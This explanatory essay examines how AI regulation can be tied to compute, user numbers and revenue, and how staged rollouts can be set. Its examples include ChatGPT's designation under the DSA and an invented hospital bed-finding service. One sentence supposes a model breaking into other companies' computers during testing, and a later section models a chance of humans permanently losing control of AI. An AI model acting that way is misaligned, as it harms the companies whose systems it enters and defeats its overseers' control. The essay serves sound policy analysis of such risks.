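The EU's AI Act ties some conditions to training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

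Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT under this law on 31 August 2026. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gives its user count as 159 million. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28.

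California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases its requirements on training compute and revenue. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic safety information and report serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

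| Law | Trigger | How well it tracks exposure to harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Not at all for ordinary use, but it can apply before anyone uses the model |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Fairly well for ordinary use, poorly for misuse by a few people |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Loosely, because revenue also depends on prices and other products |

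The best trigger depends on the harm. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that the main harms from wide use come from bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view has little effect on any one person but may shift public opinion if millions use it, even if the model isn't advanced. They think such harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are almost certainly happening already.

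A user threshold suits harms that grow with the number of users. It would take effect far too late for a model that could help one person make a biological weapon, or one that breaks into other companies' computers during testing. Compute is a crude guide to such dangers, but a developer knows how much a model used before releasing it. Revenue mainly indicates which companies can afford the paperwork, and a company that gives a powerful model away may have many users but little revenue.

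A regulator can therefore use several triggers and attach each duty to the trigger that fits it. Compute or test results could trigger security checks before release, and user numbers could trigger audits for bias. For AI agents, the regulator could count tasks instead of users.

The AI Act allows some conditions to be tied to scale. Röttger and colleagues note that it presumes a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered European businesses can use it. But the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and put off work on these wider systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

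### A trigger can be right and still come late

A user threshold can be slow to take effect, as ChatGPT's case shows. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone, more than two and a half times the threshold. Officials then had to decide whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counted as a search engine, which took until August 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had four months to comply. The extra duties will therefore start about 14 months after OpenAI reported passing the threshold.

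Two features of the law caused most of this delay. It covers only particular kinds of product, and a new technology may not fit any of them. It also gives companies time to prepare only after they have crossed the threshold. A condition could instead require companies to start preparing at half the threshold, so that the duties apply as soon as the service reaches the full threshold.

The trigger also depends on user counts that companies report themselves, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out. This matters little for a service with three times the required number, but a company near the threshold has a reason to count conservatively.

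### Where to draw the line

The EU set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute to single out the most advanced models. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) appeared in December 2024, training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and only a handful of companies made them. By April 2026, tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The increase fits the trend in training compute, which has doubled every six months on average since the early 2010s. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

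The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest their classification. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change.

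Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but a model doesn't become safer when someone else builds a larger one. Better training methods may justify lowering the threshold, since developers can now get the same capability from less compute. Regulators should raise it only if they have evidence that models just above it are no longer dangerous, perhaps because society has better defences.

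Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. In France, many labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms just below that size. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that the rules reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely. An AI developer could stay below a threshold by splitting its service between subsidiaries, or by training a model with slightly less compute and giving it more when it answers questions.

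SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue so that a company can't avoid its threshold by splitting up. The Digital Services Act makes it harder to drop in and out of its rules, because a service loses its designation only after a full year below the threshold. Regulators can also phase duties in, so that crossing a threshold doesn't bring a large new cost all at once. But some companies will stay small whatever the regulator does. If the technology's benefits appear only above a certain scale, these companies may stop growing at a size where it does harm and no good.

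### Evidence, judges and missing data

A condition is useful only if someone can produce the evidence it calls for. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), these delays were one reason the EU postponed its rules for such systems, some until August 2028. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice in the meantime.

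The judge also needs enough staff. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 people. If 30 models are above the threshold, that is about one person per model. A regulator with so few staff can charge developers for outside experts, as long as it picks the experts.

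When evidence is missing, the outcome should depend on who failed to provide it. Under the AI Act, if a developer argues that its model is not risky enough to regulate but can't back this up, the model stays in the stricter class, according to the text of Article 52 on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman. This rule is sensible because companies would otherwise benefit from not looking for problems. But if the regulator is late, a company that has met every requirement should not have to shut down. It could keep its present size while a more senior official decides.

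### Why charging for harm is not enough

A government could charge companies for any harm they cause instead of limiting their scale. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works when the developer and regulator agree about the risks, but fails when the developer is more optimistic.

Suppose each user of an AI service is worth 1 to its developer. The service either harms nobody or causes damage of 5 per user to other people. The regulator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the service is harmful, so it expects damage of 2 per user and opposes a launch. The developer puts the chance at 10 per cent. If it has to pay for any damage that actually occurs, it expects to pay 0.5 per user and make a profit of 0.5, so it launches to everyone.

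Bankruptcy makes this worse. If the developer can pay no more than it has earned, it pays at most 1 per user. Even a developer that shared the regulator's 40 per cent estimate would then expect to pay only 0.4 per user, and would launch.

The government could charge for expected damage in advance, at 2 per user. This prevents the launch, but the developer may now test the service on too many people. Suppose a test on a share *s* of the population has a probability *s*^0.2 of revealing whether the service is harmful, and the period after the test matters as much as the test itself. On the regulator's estimates, each person in the test brings an average loss of 1. An informative test leads to a full launch 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 1 per person. The value of the test, per head of population, is

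0.6*s*^0.2 − *s*.

This is highest when *s* = (0.2 × 0.6)^(1/0.8), or 7 per cent. The developer also loses 1 per person in the test, because it pays 2 and earns 1, but it is 90 per cent sure that the service is safe. It therefore maximises 0.9*s*^0.2 − *s* and tests on 12 per cent of the population.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the size of the test, here 7 per cent, and use the results to decide between release and withdrawal. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes. Charging optimistic developers more would require that knowledge, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to avoid the higher charge.

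The result depends on the assumptions that there is one developer and two periods, that everyone sees the test results, and that withdrawing the service ends its effects. The model also takes the regulator's beliefs as correct, so a regulator who is too pessimistic will choose the wrong test size. Each user brings the same benefit, so the model does not cover threshold benefits.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

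A technology that grows for years needs more than two decisions. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a limit on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the rate it would choose if it controlled the expansion and had only its own information. The company can expand more slowly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result. The regulator can do no better than follow its own plan if the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, but a company that knows more may choose to hold back. In the model, the company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. So when the company wants to slow down, society is on average at least as well off as under the regulator's plan. The regulator therefore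 doesn't have to find out what the company knows or how much it stands to gain.

The guarantee holds if:

- the technology is either good, and gets better with scale, or bad, and gets worse;
- nobody can reduce its scale once it has grown;
- the company knows at least as much as the regulator;
- the company's interests differ from society's only in its greater appetite for risk.

A threshold benefit violates the first assumption. A company might stop growing before it reaches the threshold because further growth was unprofitable, leaving society with the harm and none of the benefit. For such a technology, the regulator also needs a rule for stalled growth, requiring the company to resume growing by a certain date or shrink.

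The rule of three gives a simple way to choose a speed, which the theorem does not. If a harm has not appeared in *n* uses, the next *m* uses should cause no more than about 3*m*/*n* cases. A next stage as large as all the earlier ones combined could therefore cause up to about three cases, and one ten times as large could cause up to about 30. These numbers are the same whether the service has a thousand users or a million, so the regulator can limit the damage from unseen harms by limiting the growth rate. But *n* should include only uses old enough for the harm to have appeared, which for Dengvaxia would have meant waiting until the third year.

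### Promising both safety and a date

Governments that fear falling behind a rival want to limit delay as well as danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise to do both. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, a rate nobody has measured.

Gan's example uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, unregulated AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of it. The regulator promises to keep the risk of losing control below about 5 per cent a month and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so the developer has at most 30 months.

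Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If *h* is this unprotected danger, *c* is the ceiling and *g* is the fastest monthly rate at which research can reduce danger, the developer needs at least

ln(*h*/*c*)/*g*

months. Gan's figures give ln 57 ≈ 4.05 and *g* ≈ 0.236, so the minimum is about 17 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. That fits within the 30 months. But if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

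A simple plan works if productivity is 69 per cent or more. The developer spends a year only on safety research, then develops its models at the original pace. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year this development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 per cent productivity, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and this delay reduces the value of five years of service by 13 per cent. Gan leaves open whether any plan works between 57 and 69 per cent.

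These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers typically put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, not 75. The model also assumes that the developer obeys and that someone can measure the monthly risk, which no regulator can do reliably today. The arithmetic is still a useful check on any regulator who promises both safety and a date, because a regulator who cannot say how fast protection will improve may have to break one of those promises. In Gan's example, keeping risk under the ceiling with half the assumed productivity would delay development by 25 months instead of 12.

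Gan also finds two problems with simpler rules. Staying exactly at a monthly ceiling on risk for 30 months would mean a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a regulator should limit the total risk as well. Slowing down can also increase risk if the extra time produces no useful research. In one version, where safety research achieves nothing, limits on the use of computing power raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models are in use for longer.

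### Pilots that never end

A pilot can continue for years because officials risk blame for an accident if they expand it and have to admit that it failed if they close it. In Uganda, 23 of 36 mobile-phone health projects from 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot phase. In 2012 the health ministry ordered a halt to such projects until it could coordinate them.

An endless pilot is especially bad for a technology whose benefit appears only at sufficient scale, so a deadline for the decision helps. The regulator may sometimes need more time, but it should have to name the question it will use that time to answer, and it should get only one extension.

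### Goals that move after bad results

When a service misses its target, the company may say the target was wrong. Sometimes the company is right, as critics of the 80 per cent condition for rubella vaccine were. But the regulator still has to set targets in advance, as medical researchers do with stopping boundaries.

A regulator can allow changes to the conditions without letting a company use them to excuse a failed stage by applying the changes only to later stages and publishing the reasons before those stages produce results. If the measure used to judge a stage was faulty, the company can repeat that stage at the same size.

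Koh and Sanguanmoo have a related result about regulators who change their minds. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, their speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have good reason to replace later, provided the technology can have only a finite number of sizes. The policy already lowers the limit after bad news, so the regulator doesn't need a new policy. However, the result assumes a regulator who cares only about society's welfare, so it doesn't cover officials who give in to lobbying.

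### When stopping costs too much

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge gave an example of how hard it is to foresee harm. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission on motor cars thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people understood the car's larger effects, they had built their towns around it.

Suppose a service does 3 units of net harm a year and will run for ten more years unless the regulator closes it. If closing the pilot would do 1 unit of harm, the regulator should close it and prevent 30. But if the service grows until people depend on it, closing it might do 40 units of harm. The regulator should then let it continue, even though people would be better off overall if it had never grown.

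Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still control after they discover a mistake, and keeping mistakes easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasts would solve this. For a service deployed in stages, this means keeping an alternative available and regularly practising a shutdown. If hospitals can't manage a single day without an AI system, officials should find out before it spreads to more of them. However, patients lose the benefit of the service on practice days.

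### Predictions that could fail

The hardest case is still the developer who says the benefit will come later. In the opening example, measuring the benefit could not distinguish the two programmes until coverage passed 60 per cent. The developer should therefore have to predict an intermediate result that would probably not occur if the benefit were not coming.

Suppose a regulator thinks that a promise has an even chance of being true. The developer makes a prediction that has a 90 per cent chance of success if the promise is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. Success raises the regulator's confidence to

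0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 per cent,

while failure lowers it to 12.5 per cent. A prediction that user numbers will grow is much less useful, because people may flock to a service that never delivers its promised benefit. If its chances of success are 90 and 80 per cent, success raises the regulator's confidence only to 53 per cent.

Bedfinder is an invented AI service for a region with 40 hospitals. When a hospital is full, Bedfinder looks for a suitable bed in the other hospitals that use it and arranges a transfer. Each hospital makes about 200 requests a month. The health authority thinks the service is worth its cost and risk only if it eventually finds beds for at least 60 per cent of requests.

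The developer says any other hospital has a 5 per cent chance of having a suitable bed. If these chances are independent, Bedfinder will find a bed with probability 1 − 0.95^(*n* − 1) when *n* hospitals take part. But hospitals may fill up together, for example during a flu outbreak. Suppose they are all full half the time, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a suitable bed the rest of the time. The average is still 5 per cent, but the service will never be good enough, because it will fail at least half the time however many hospitals join.

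| Hospitals using Bedfinder | Beds found if hospitals fill up independently | Beds found if they fill up together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 37% | 31% |
| 20 | 62% | 43% |
| 40 | 86% | 49% |

With five hospitals, the two possibilities are almost impossible to tell apart, but with ten they differ by 6 percentage points, and the authority would have about 12,000 requests in six months to measure the difference. If the promise is false, the authority can find out while three-quarters of the hospitals are still not involved.

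### A specimen condition

The authority could give Bedfinder permission on these terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scale | Bedfinder may serve 5 hospitals and make up to 1,500 transfers, then 10 hospitals and 5,000 transfers, then 20 hospitals and 16,000 transfers, then all 40 hospitals. The authority chooses the hospitals by lot. |
| Harm | Independent doctors review transfers for serious errors. If they find more than 10 in any successive 1,000 transfers, Bedfinder makes no new transfers until the authority has investigated. |
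| Benefit | Bedfinder must find beds for at least 34 per cent of requests with 10 hospitals and 53 per cent with 20. In the 20-hospital stage, patients must also wait at least a tenth less time for a bed than patients in the other 20 hospitals. |
| Decision | Each stage lasts six months, and the 10-hospital stage must include January and February. The authority then has two months to expand, hold, shrink or stop the service. It first publishes advice from a panel that the company neither chooses nor pays. |
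| Delay | The authority may hold a stage once, for six months, to answer a question it has named. If it misses its deadline, the service keeps its present size and the health minister decides within a month. |
| Missing data | Bedfinder may not expand while it owes the authority data. After 30 days, it returns to the size of the previous stage, or closes if it is still in the first. |
| Stopping | Every hospital keeps staff who can arrange transfers by telephone, and works without Bedfinder one day a month. After an order to stop, Bedfinder arranges no new transfers, and hospitals complete those under way. |
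| Changes | A change to these terms applies only to later stages. The authority publishes its reasons before those stages begin. |
| Expiry | Permission ends nine months after a stage or hold begins, unless the authority or minister has approved the next step. If Bedfinder fails a benefit test again after a hold, permission ends, even if the company says it needs more hospitals. |

The limit on errors allows for chance variation. If hospitals normally make 4 serious errors per 1,000 transfers, a service with the same error rate would exceed the limit in about 0.3 per cent of batches, while one with three times that rate would exceed it in about 65 per cent.

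The growth rate is a compromise. If Bedfinder works as promised, it will make about 1,100 transfers in the first stage and 4,400 in the second. A kind of harm that did not appear in the first stage could happen about 12 times in the second. The authority could add a stage with seven hospitals to reduce this number, but patients would wait longer for a service that might help them.

The benefit test is less precise than you'd expect from the number of requests, because a single flu outbreak can affect thousands of them at once. One mild winter might make Bedfinder look better than it is. Before moving any patients, the authority should therefore check old bed records, which may already show whether the hospitals tend to fill up together.
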